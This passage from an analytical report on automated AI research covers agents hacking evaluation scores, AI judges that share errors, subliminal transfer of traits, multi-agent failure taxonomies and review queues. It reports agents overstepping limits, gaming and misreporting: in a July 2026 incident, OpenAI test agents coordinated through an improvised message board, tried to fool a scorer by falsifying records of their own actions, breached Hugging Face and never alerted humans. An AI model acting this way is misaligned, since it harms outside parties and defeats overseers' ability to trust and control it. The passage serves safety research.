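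That is a fall from 21 cases to 12. The reduction is probably real, although the final agent's advantage over the production agent is only three cases. The numbers also seem sensitive to the scoring method, since Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) gives the figures from Weco's first report in July as a fall from 63% to 34%.

It is less clear that the hidden tests caused the reduction. Hidden grading plausibly favored agents whose gains were real, and every request for code in the final agent's program includes a reminder that a private test will decide the score. But Weco didn't run a comparison using only public scores, and Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites mattered. With hidden tests throughout, the final agent still hacked the measure in nearly a third of cases.

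The final agent also contains at least one part that does nothing. When the researchers replayed a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions with a lucky high score, they found that it had never changed a choice. The base-rate example would lead us to expect parts like this. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can make a worse agent the starting point for everything that follows.

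Hidden checks gave a more encouraging result in the August study of agents that repaired known faults in a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the strongest repairs on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements held in all three tests.

### A score against 300 people

A hidden test can show that a gain in the score is real, but the score may measure something people don't care about. In May 2026, Prolific, which recruits research participants, compared an automated loop's score with human preferences.

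Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 used Karpathy's autoresearch loop to train a small chat model to give better replies. The agent had 50 attempts over about eight hours, but five failed before they began. The score was how often the trained model favored the reply that a public dataset marked as the better of two. It is defined so that an untrained model gets 0.500, the same as chance.

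The loop did badly. One attempt reached 0.508, but the agent couldn't reproduce it. Autoresearch evaluates each attempt on a single run, so it had kept a lucky result and built on it. The agent's final recipe scored 0.492.

A researcher then spent about five minutes asking the same model, in an ordinary conversation, to review the attempts and propose something new. It suggested training a small add-on (an adapter) instead of the whole model, and using only pairs in which one reply was clearly better. Those changes raised the score to 0.628, and a larger adapter raised it to 0.648. The agent had mentioned adapters early in its solo run but never tried them.

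Finally, 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between replies, without knowing which model had written which.

| Recipe | Automatic score | Win rate against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A: default settings | 0.464 | 52.7% (44–61) |
| B: the agent's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% (43–61) |
| C: small adapter, clearer data | 0.628 | 66.4% (58–74) |
| D: larger adapter, clearer data | 0.648 | 59.7% (51–68) |

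The score ranked the two good recipes above the two weak ones. Prolific reports a strong rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and people's overall ranking, but with only four recipes, a random ranking would do at least that well one time in six.

Prolific also argues that the score is misleading for the top models, because people ranked C above D overall. The dataset's labels came from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so the score rewards replies that GPT-4 would rate highly. Prolific thinks the larger adapter made D imitate GPT-4 too closely. This is plausible, but when people compared C and D directly, D won 52.1% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie, so the data don't show which is better.

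Prolific's technical report *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* reports how often people preferred the lower-scoring model's reply to individual prompts. They did so in 183 of 427 cases (43%) across all eight categories of prompt. The rate was 29% for personal advice and 60% for prompts about emotional tone, where the score did worse than chance. Some disagreement is inevitable because several of the models were about equally good. Still, the score would have given little help to a developer who wanted a warmer chat model. As Prolific points out, the study covers one run on one small model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other tasks.

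### Mistakes that judges share

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

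Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers. Mistakes also coincided more between more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and this affects accurate models most. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain all of it, because the effect also appeared when 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions.

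Shared mistakes also help to explain self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, too highly. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias even when a preference for the judge's own style could play no role, because they used one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. An older model that grades its successor could therefore miss real improvements and pass the faults they share.

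Newer AI judges still tend to make the same errors as one another. Rao and Callison-Burch had AI judges make 5,003 grading decisions for which human grades existed. The judges included three language models from different companies and two "decision models", cheap classifiers that return a probability for each possible grade and write no explanation. On the errors that one classifier, Jev, made most confidently, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, even though the two kinds of judge work very differently. If their errors were independent, they would have agreed about 50% of the time.

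Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system in which a classifier handles the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Even with the cutoffs chosen in hindsight, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

Some of these errors may be differences in convention. On six of the seven collections with graded scales, Jev and the language models were harsher on average than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions. The judges would then be less wrong than they look, but they would still be a problem for a pipeline, because they would all push research in the same direction, away from what people wanted.

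In Anthropic's retrospective test of automated code review, the reviewer caught only about a third of the bugs that had got past engineers and caused incidents, so it would have missed about two thirds of them. This miss rate comes from real work and is comparable to the 60% in the earlier example. Using two thirds instead of 60% there gives a spurious share of 67%.

That comparison is unfair to the reviewer in one respect, since bugs that cause incidents are likely to be harder to spot than most. Catching a third of what skilled engineers missed is useful. But the test covered only bugs that had caused incidents, so it didn't measure how many correct changes the reviewer would have flagged by mistake. If it flagged many, engineers might start to ignore it.

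### Models that work on their own tests

AI systems increasingly maintain the evaluators that grade AI systems' work. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, that it had used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic says this creates a risk that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems meant to measure it.

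Anthropic judged the risk small for this model because models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, because Anthropic looked for that evidence partly with evaluations that the model had helped to repair. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, an outside critique, argues that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

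A model could also cause problems here without bad intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that teams in a hurry may accept code changes they don't fully understand. AIDE² shows how this might happen. One task's hidden scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But a patch that turns a crash into partial credit tends to raise the agent's grade, and so would a patch that gave undeserved credit. The loop rewards both, so someone had to read the patch to know which kind it was.

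Anthropic relied on people for its most important judgment about automated research, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. Benchmark scores below a certain level would have let Anthropic easily rule this out, but the model had roughly reached that level. Anthropic therefore used qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, although some thought it could with sufficiently good supporting software.

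### Can AI check AI?

The case for relying on AI evaluators can be set out like this:

1. Checking research is easier than doing it.
2. So a model that is good enough to do the research is good enough to check it.
3. AI checks are cheap enough to run several on every change.
4. Several checks together miss very little.
5. So AI checks can keep bad changes out of a pipeline, however much it produces.

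Checking some research is easier than doing it. Anyone can time a program, and the methods from the April experiment were much quicker to verify than to invent. Checking may not be easier for open-ended work, where nobody can specify in advance what a good result is. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026) starts from cases where even human experts cannot reliably assess the output, which leaves the model itself as the best evaluator available.

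Tang adds that a single copy of a model struggles to criticize its own complex reasoning, so a model that can do the work can't necessarily check it. Tang's solution is to have one model play several roles and evaluate the results, which raised performance per unit of output by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four public benchmarks. The gain shows that the arrangement is useful, but not that the roles catch each other's blind spots, because every role runs on the same model. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that poor self-evaluation is one reason AI can't yet improve itself without people, since a system that can't judge the quality of what it has built may stall after one round.

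Jev made its 5,003 grading decisions in 29 seconds for about six cents, while the most expensive of the three language models cost about $20.

The argument depends mostly on whether several checks together miss very little, and shared errors make that less likely. One response is to choose judges that differ more. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which juries of small models from different companies reduced bias. But their own three language models also came from different companies and still repeated Jev's mistakes, so using models from several companies is probably a modest improvement.

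Disagreement between AI judges can reveal errors without an answer key. If two judges give opposite verdicts on 30 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong at least 15 times. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops this idea into a method that finds every set of error rates logically consistent with the judges' answers, including sets with correlated errors. This kind of method can't detect an error that every judge shares, because two judges who agree on all 100 questions could both be right every time or both be wrong every time.

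A stronger safeguard is to keep some evaluators outside the loop. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) uses this approach with an agent that writes benchmarks. AI solvers inside the loop attempt each new task, and the agent uses their scores to judge how hard the task is. Because the agent might produce tasks that only seem hard, the researchers also test them on outside solvers whose results the agent never sees. An outside evaluator can share blind spots with those inside, but the agent gets no feedback from it that would help the agent learn them. This advantage disappears if people repeatedly use the outside results to decide which research to keep.

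*Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) argues that evaluators should be improved systematically and automatically along with the agents they evaluate. There is a good case for this, since a fixed test eventually becomes too easy. But something then has to decide whether a new evaluator is better than the old one, and if that is another AI judge, it needs to be evaluated too.

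Formal proof avoids the problem of shared errors where it applies. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects a flawed argument even if every AI judge would have accepted it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes this as the purest case of an automatic verifier. However, a proof establishes only the statement that someone wrote down, and no theorem establishes that a chat model flatters its users less.

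Most automated research lacks checks this strong. Ding and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for the difference between AI research systems' claims and what an outsider can confirm. Of the 24 systems they examined, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems ran a closed loop of research. Seven of these were checked only by mechanical re-runs, and for an eighth, its authors claimed validation without an outside check. The only one with external validation predates language models. The sample is small and the coders agreed less about autonomy than about released files, so these counts are approximate. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Qingsong Wen, 2026), a survey of a wider field, also names feedback quality and independent validation as central constraints.

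When no proof or outside measurement can settle a research question, people can still measure how often the AI judges are wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring this against correct answers for each pairing of a judge and a model it grades. This takes a lot of human labeling. Suppose people identify 100 bad changes in the 700-change example, and the evaluator passes five of them. Its true rate of passing bad changes could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, which puts the share of accepted improvements that are spurious between just over half and about 86%. People would also need to repeat the labeling whenever the agents or the judge changed.

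## How failures arise and spread among many agents

When a mistake gets past an evaluator, other agents build on it, though they may do everything else correctly. Some failures start without a mistake, when agents that each behave sensibly get in one another's way or help one another do something nobody wanted.

### Four kinds of failure

Take the pipeline that is supposed to make a chat model less flattering, this time with a separate agent at each stage.

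An error spreads when one agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input. Suppose the agent that writes the training conversations swaps two labels, so that flattering replies count as the good ones. The other three agents make no mistakes of their own, but one trains the model on the mislabeled data, an analyst agent reports that the method increases flattery, and the agent that proposed the method drops a good idea.

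Context loss means that an agent no longer has, or no longer uses, information from earlier in the work. Drift means that the work moves away from the plan, often by small steps that each seem reasonable. An agent might find that training takes too long, switch to a tenth of the data, and forget to do the same for the comparison model. The experiment still produces a result, but researchers can't use it to answer the original question because the two models were trained on different amounts of data.

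Agents conflict when one blocks or undoes another's work, and they duplicate work when they do the same thing without knowing it. Two agents editing the same training script can each make a sound change, but the script may crash when the changes are combined. Anthropic's research agents duplicated work in April when they had no separate starting directions.

Agents can, without planning to, help one another reach a goal in a way that the people who set the task did not want. Suppose a developer has three agents repeat an experiment separately to see whether a result holds. If the agents find each other's notes and settle on a shared figure, the developer gets three matching results that provide no more evidence than one. A shared message channel would reduce conflict and duplication among these agents, but it would also make such cooperation easier.

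*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts failures in systems run by a single organization into two broader categories. Miscoordination includes misread messages and faulty handoffs, while propagation is the spread of errors, false beliefs, sensitive data and malicious instructions from agent to agent. Unplanned cooperation fits neither category well, because the agents may understand each other perfectly and pass on true information.

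### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an experiment takes 50 steps, each step is 98% reliable, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

Now add a check after each step that catches and repairs 80% of errors. An error then survives in only 0.4% of steps, and the chance of a clean result rises to about 82%. In general, for n steps with an error rate of p and a check that repairs a share d of the errors:

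chance of a clean result = (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

| Assumptions for a 50-step chain | Chance of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 2% error rate, no checks | 36% |
| 2% error rate, checks repair 80% of errors | 82% |
| 2% error rate, checks repair 95% of errors | 95% |
| 2% error rate, checks repair only 30% of errors | 49% |
| Error rate rises steadily from 2% to 5%, no checks | 17% |

The formula assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, and that the checks work equally well at every step. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a real pipeline.

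Errors often cluster in difficult tasks, which makes the formula too pessimistic about the share of clean runs. Suppose nine tasks in ten are so easy that no step fails, while in the rest each step fails 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 2%, but 90% of runs are clean. In the remaining runs, about ten of the 50 steps go wrong. A developer who knew only the average would expect many slightly faulty experiments but would get a few with many errors.

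A checker that shares the worker's blind spots will also catch fewer of that worker's errors than its average catch rate suggests. If it catches only 30% of them, the chance of a clean result falls from 82% to 49%. An error that gets past the first check may become harder to catch later, because the work built on it will be consistent with it. Agents may also become less reliable as a long task goes on, as in the last row of the table.

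The same arithmetic applies to agents that work in parallel on parts of one result. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a theorem that assumes errors are independent, any uncaught error ruins the result, and a central checker catches a constant share of errors. When errors are rare, a checker that catches three quarters of them should cut the failure rate to about a quarter.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and computing budget for every team. Errors multiplied 17.2 times relative to a single agent when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4 times when a central coordinator checked the work first.

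Even with a central check, whether a team beat a single agent depended on the task. The best team beat a single agent by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. A research pipeline includes both kinds of work. Agents can try many ideas in parallel, but taking one experiment from hypothesis to conclusion is sequential, so splitting it among agents may make the results worse.

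### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes errors and drift in an actual research pipeline. Trehan and Chopra built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to generate an idea, turn it into hypotheses, plan experiments, evaluate the output, decide on revisions and outline a paper. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The agents passed work along through a shared folder.

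The researchers tried four machine learning ideas. One failed while the agents were running the experiment, and two failed at evaluation. The fourth became a paper on why a method of detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) can fail. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted it as one of 48 papers from 254 valid submissions.

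Trehan and Chopra identified six failure modes that kept recurring:

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Bias toward training data | An agent told to search for the newest version of a software library skipped the search and installed a familiar one |
| Implementation drift | An agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one when training was slow |
| Loss of memory and context | The coding agent made up its own settings instead of using those in the plan |
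| Overexcitement | Agents reported success when the experiment had clearly failed |
| Too little domain knowledge | Agents went on testing a hypothesis although their baseline was 95% below established results |
| Weak scientific taste | Agents ran an experiment with one random seed, so they could not tell an effect from luck |

The drift was worst when agents met a technical obstacle. In one case, the plan was to combine a model that predicts how an environment will behave with a method of searching through possible future actions. The agent ran into time limits after completing only 1% of the training steps. It then rewrote the program around a simpler standard approach, which it described as more efficient. The new program was more likely to finish, but it left out the combination that the experiment was supposed to test.

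In another attempt, the agent made an error in the baseline, the existing method it would compare the new one against. It kept simplifying the experiment instead of finding the cause.

Most of these problems could affect a single agent working alone, but the overexcitement also spread from one agent to another. The agents that evaluated the experiments relied on report files from the execution stage and didn't examine the raw logs, so they repeated the reports' optimism.

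Trehan and Chopra recommend that evaluators work from raw data. They also separated writing code from running it, to allow a check in between, and kept the experiment's settings in a file that every prompt referred to. They didn't test these remedies one at a time, so it is unclear how much each helped.

People caught many of the failures that the agents missed. Because people ended most of the failed experiments, the agent responsible for revisions rarely had anything to do. In the successful project, nobody noticed that some of the output was degenerate until a person intervened. People also edited the paper twice, partly to tone down its claims.

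Four ideas are far too few to estimate how often automated research fails. The models also date from 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's nine agents, which had a newer model and a clear score to aim for, kept running useful experiments for five days. Outdated libraries are probably a smaller problem now, but using a better model doesn't help if the evaluator never opens the logs.

### The 2025 taxonomy and its successors

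The usual starting point for classifying these failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* after noticing that teams of agents often did barely better than single agents on popular benchmarks. Six human experts helped analyze how seven widely used systems handled more than 200 tasks. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the taxonomy now covers 1,642 traces, or records of what agents did, and sorts their failures into 14 modes.

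These failure modes fall into three categories. System design failures include disobeying the task's specification and repeating completed steps. "Inter-agent misalignment", which here means poor coordination rather than harmful goals, includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring other agents' input. Task verification failures include stopping too early and approving faulty output.

The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but researchers have since made several changes to it, including to which failures matter most. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models and found that incorrect verification best separated failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 94% and 50%.

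Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a run that checks its final answer and still gets it wrong must contain a faulty check. More surprisingly, half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained one, so a correct result is weak evidence that the checks behind it work.

The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme that divides failures in handoffs between agents into missing data, references whose meaning shifts, corrupted content, and receivers that lack an ability they need. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examines conversations between agents that each hold part of a puzzle. Sometimes an agent invents content, fails to ask a question, or ends the conversation before the agents have combined what they know. In other cases, the agent that proposes an answer also confirms it, when the receiving agent should have worked it out again. A research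 pipeline has the same problem if the agent that ran an experiment also confirms the result.

More discussion doesn't always improve agents' answers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of debating agents in which pressure to agree could silence a minority that was right. For high-risk settings, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) recommends preserving disagreements, checking evidence and involving human reviewers. It also presents its list of communication failures as a basis for early warnings. But it examined only conversations that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often these failures appear in conversations that end in a correct one. A monitor based on them could raise many false alarms.

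Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines what changes when each agent has a private context. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing a shared conversation history, can't occur then, but new ones appear, including an agent not discovering that another has a needed ability.

All of this work mainly classifies ways agents fail to complete a task. MAST has a failure mode for an agent that disobeys its instructions, but none for a group that coordinates well to get around them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* partly explains why such coordination is hard to catch. Interactions can cause failures that no single component shows, so checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

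### Traits that pass through training data

A fault can also pass between models that never exchange a message, if one trains on data the other generated. In a pipeline that builds its own successors, this can happen whenever an agent writes training examples.

Reading the examples and removing the bad ones may not be enough, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* in 2025. They gave a model a trait, such as a liking for owls, and had this "teacher" produce only sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the original model, on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

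The same thing happened with a teacher that the researchers had trained into harmful behavior. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but some of the student's answers to ordinary questions were still harmful.

The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the trait isn't a coded message that any reader could learn to spot. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers pulls its parameters toward the teacher's, so it can acquire the teacher's other traits too.

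The experiments were deliberately simple, and real training sets mix data from many sources, which may dilute the effect. But the condition the effect depends on is common in AI development, since companies often use one version of a model to generate data for the next.

OpenAI now plans to filter synthetic data more strictly for anything that could reinforce misaligned behavior, and to test the alignment of models it uses as teachers. Filtering helps when the fault is visible in the data, but testing the teacher is the better safeguard when it isn't, because testers can ask the teacher about topics the data doesn't cover.

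### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI announced these plans after the clearest case so far of unplanned cooperation. In July 2026, agents it was testing found one another and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by using one specified weakness. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards off to measure their full abilities. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

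Warning signs had appeared by May, when an agent in training that lacked a file left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents to upload it. Others began leaving notes too. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July, which erased the messages, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the agents' communication was.

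On July 8, agents started communicating again. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by three outside researchers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what followed. An agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas, which started what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

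Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such scorer, so submitting the flags would have earned full marks.

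On July 9, the agent that had started the board passed on this false belief. It gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and told it that the scorer was strict. The new agent became a coordinator, and hundreds of agents were soon working on ways to fool a check that didn't exist, including by falsifying the records of their own actions.

The agents also had conflicts. They developed rules for claiming ownership of work, asking others to hold off and vetoing plans, which sometimes worked. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. Another found that someone had overwritten its files despite its request to hold off, and the coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts".

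On July 10, some agents gained access to Hugging Face accounts. The next day, they reached the company's internal systems, and hundreds of other agents stopped what they were doing to join. Message traffic peaked that day, and the attack was most intense from then until July 13. Early on July 12, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an external process had shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

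By then, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | First messages between agents in the new evaluation |
| 11–13 | Height of the attack |
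| 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

The alert on July 19 was about later activity by agents on OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI then shut down the research model behind most of the attack and paused some of its training.

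The investigators told Forlini (2026), for Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. This fits the sequence of events, since the agents could already generate flags before the attack. Early news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers.

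Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour. The labelers found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89, so the two motives often overlapped. When the labelers had to pick one main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' work for about 30%. The exact shares are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and the labelers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

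The 198 impossible tasks, which no model had solved, made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

### What tests of single agents would miss

Testing agents one at a time could have revealed some of the behaviors that contributed to the failure. When OpenAI reviewed past training, it found individual agents that cheated on tasks, probed systems they should have left alone, and kept trying when they should have given up. Predicting how a large group would behave from such tests would have been much harder.

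A group failure can start with a rare act by a single agent. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board. A test of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The other agents only need to be willing to join the board once it exists, which takes far less initiative.

Reducing each agent's failure rate helps. OpenAI reports that using the instructions and software from its public products can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. If starting a board also became 100 times rarer, the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would start one would fall from 95% to about 3%. It would return to 95% if the developer ran 100 times as many agents.

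Agents also influenced each other's decisions. Many recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely refrained. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." On July 11, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of another agent succeeding.

Peer pressure doesn't fully explain that rise, because the agents had also just learned that the attack worked, which gave each of them a better reason to try it. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving agents the same information with and without signs that others were taking part. The investigators couldn't make this comparison because they had only the records of what happened.

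Peers occasionally held an agent back. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it put the idea to the board first. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent complied. But the veto covered only the email, and the attack continued.

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help others in the group cheat. Other agents recruited them for this and sometimes pressured them. An ordinary test would record such an agent as having failed its task, with the same score as an agent that was merely incompetent.

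Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. Nobody has tested this by running a single agent for as long with the same resources. The claim is plausible because agents could pass on discoveries before their budgets ran out and didn't have to repeat one another's failed experiments.

Even a large group of agents may not include one that reports the others. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some didn't see it as their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Testing a single agent can't measure whether agents will report each other, because that agent has no others to report.

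OpenAI traces the cooperation partly to training. It had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to use improvised channels when that tool was unavailable. Training rewarded some of this behavior, which reinforced it. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with agents that were not supposed to have it, rose sharply. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, so a developer tracking only that rate would have missed the change.

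A test for this kind of cooperation needs many agents, some tasks they can't complete honestly, and a way for them to discover one another. It also needs containment that holds if they discover one another, because the ExploitGym run met the other three conditions by accident.

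## Decision latency and the backlog of human review

When agents spread a mistake or start helping one another do something nobody wanted, the damage depends partly on how long people take to respond. Decision latency is the time from an event that calls for a human decision until that decision takes effect, and making the decision can be the shortest part of it.

### From the event to a decision that takes effect

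Suppose that the agent that removed the medical conversations from the flattery test did so at 1 a.m. The response might go like this:

| Part of the latency | What happens | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the event | A monitoring program flags the deletion at 1:30 a.m. | 30 minutes |
| Bringing it to a person | A researcher sees the alert at 8:30 | 7 hours |
| Understanding it | The researcher works out which results used the altered test | 2 hours |
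| Deciding | The researcher and a colleague agree to restore the test and discard those results | 30 minutes |
| Making the decision take effect | They stop the running experiments and go back to the last sound version | 1 hour |

The total is eleven hours. A monitor that detected the deletion instantly would save no time, because the researcher still wouldn't see the alert until 8:30. Phoning the researcher at 1:30 could save seven hours.

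Engineers usually use "latency" to mean the computing delay of a single step, such as the seconds between sending a model a prompt and getting an answer. Faster chips shorten that delay but not the overnight wait for a researcher to review the agents' work, and they let the agents do more work during that wait.

A problem can go undetected for longer than a monitor's stated review time. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of completion and alerted staff to serious cases. But *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account of building software at OpenAI entirely with agents, describes single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers slept. If a monitor waits for such a run to end, it may flag something from the first hour more than five hours after it happened. OpenAI said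 that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

A quick decision doesn't help if the people making it have misunderstood the event. Before OpenAI's July incident, staff found the agents' message board and advised that the run could continue, because nobody yet understood how important the messages were.

The time needed to carry out a decision to stop something depends on what people have to stop. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company saw new kinds of failure in a long-running model, paused access to it, and restored limited access after adding monitoring. Only a limited group inside the company was using the model. Recalling a flawed dataset that other teams have already trained on would take much longer.

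### A queue close to capacity

Latency also depends on how much other work is waiting. Suppose reviewers working in shifts can handle 50 changes a day, or one every 29 minutes on average. Changes arrive at random, and some take longer to review than others. The simplest model of such a queue treats the reviewers as a single desk that handles one change at a time. It gives

mean time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

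with capacity and arrivals both in changes per day. The time covers the wait and the review itself. Multiplying it by the arrival rate gives the average number of changes that are waiting or under review.

| Arrivals per day | Share of time reviewers are busy | Mean time in the system | Changes in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 day | 4 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 day | 24 |
| 49.5 | 99% | 2 days | 99 |
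| 60 | 100% | Keeps rising | Grows by 10 a day |

Increasing arrivals from 40 to 48 adds 20% more work but makes the delay five times as long. Reviewers can't use a quiet hour to review changes that haven't arrived yet, so they lose that time. When they have little time to spare, clearing the backlog from one busy spell takes them days.

If 60 changes arrive each day and reviewers can check only 50, the backlog grows by 10 a day. After 30 days, 300 changes are waiting, and a new one waits six days for review.

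Reviewers who can handle 50 changes a day but receive 40 are idle a fifth of the time. If a manager mistakes this idle time for waste and cuts capacity to 40 a day, the average delay will keep growing.

Waits in real pipelines can be longer or shorter than the model predicts. Agents that start together tend to finish together, so their changes arrive in bursts, which lengthens the queue. Reviewers can also take urgent changes first, which shortens the wait for those changes and lengthens it for the rest. The model also assumes that reviewers remain equally careful as the backlog grows.

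### How much gets built on an unreviewed result

If a person is in the loop, waiting costs the pipeline time. If the person is on the loop, the pipeline carries on and builds on a result nobody has reviewed. The amount of work it does in the meantime is the exposure:

exposure = pipeline speed × decision latency

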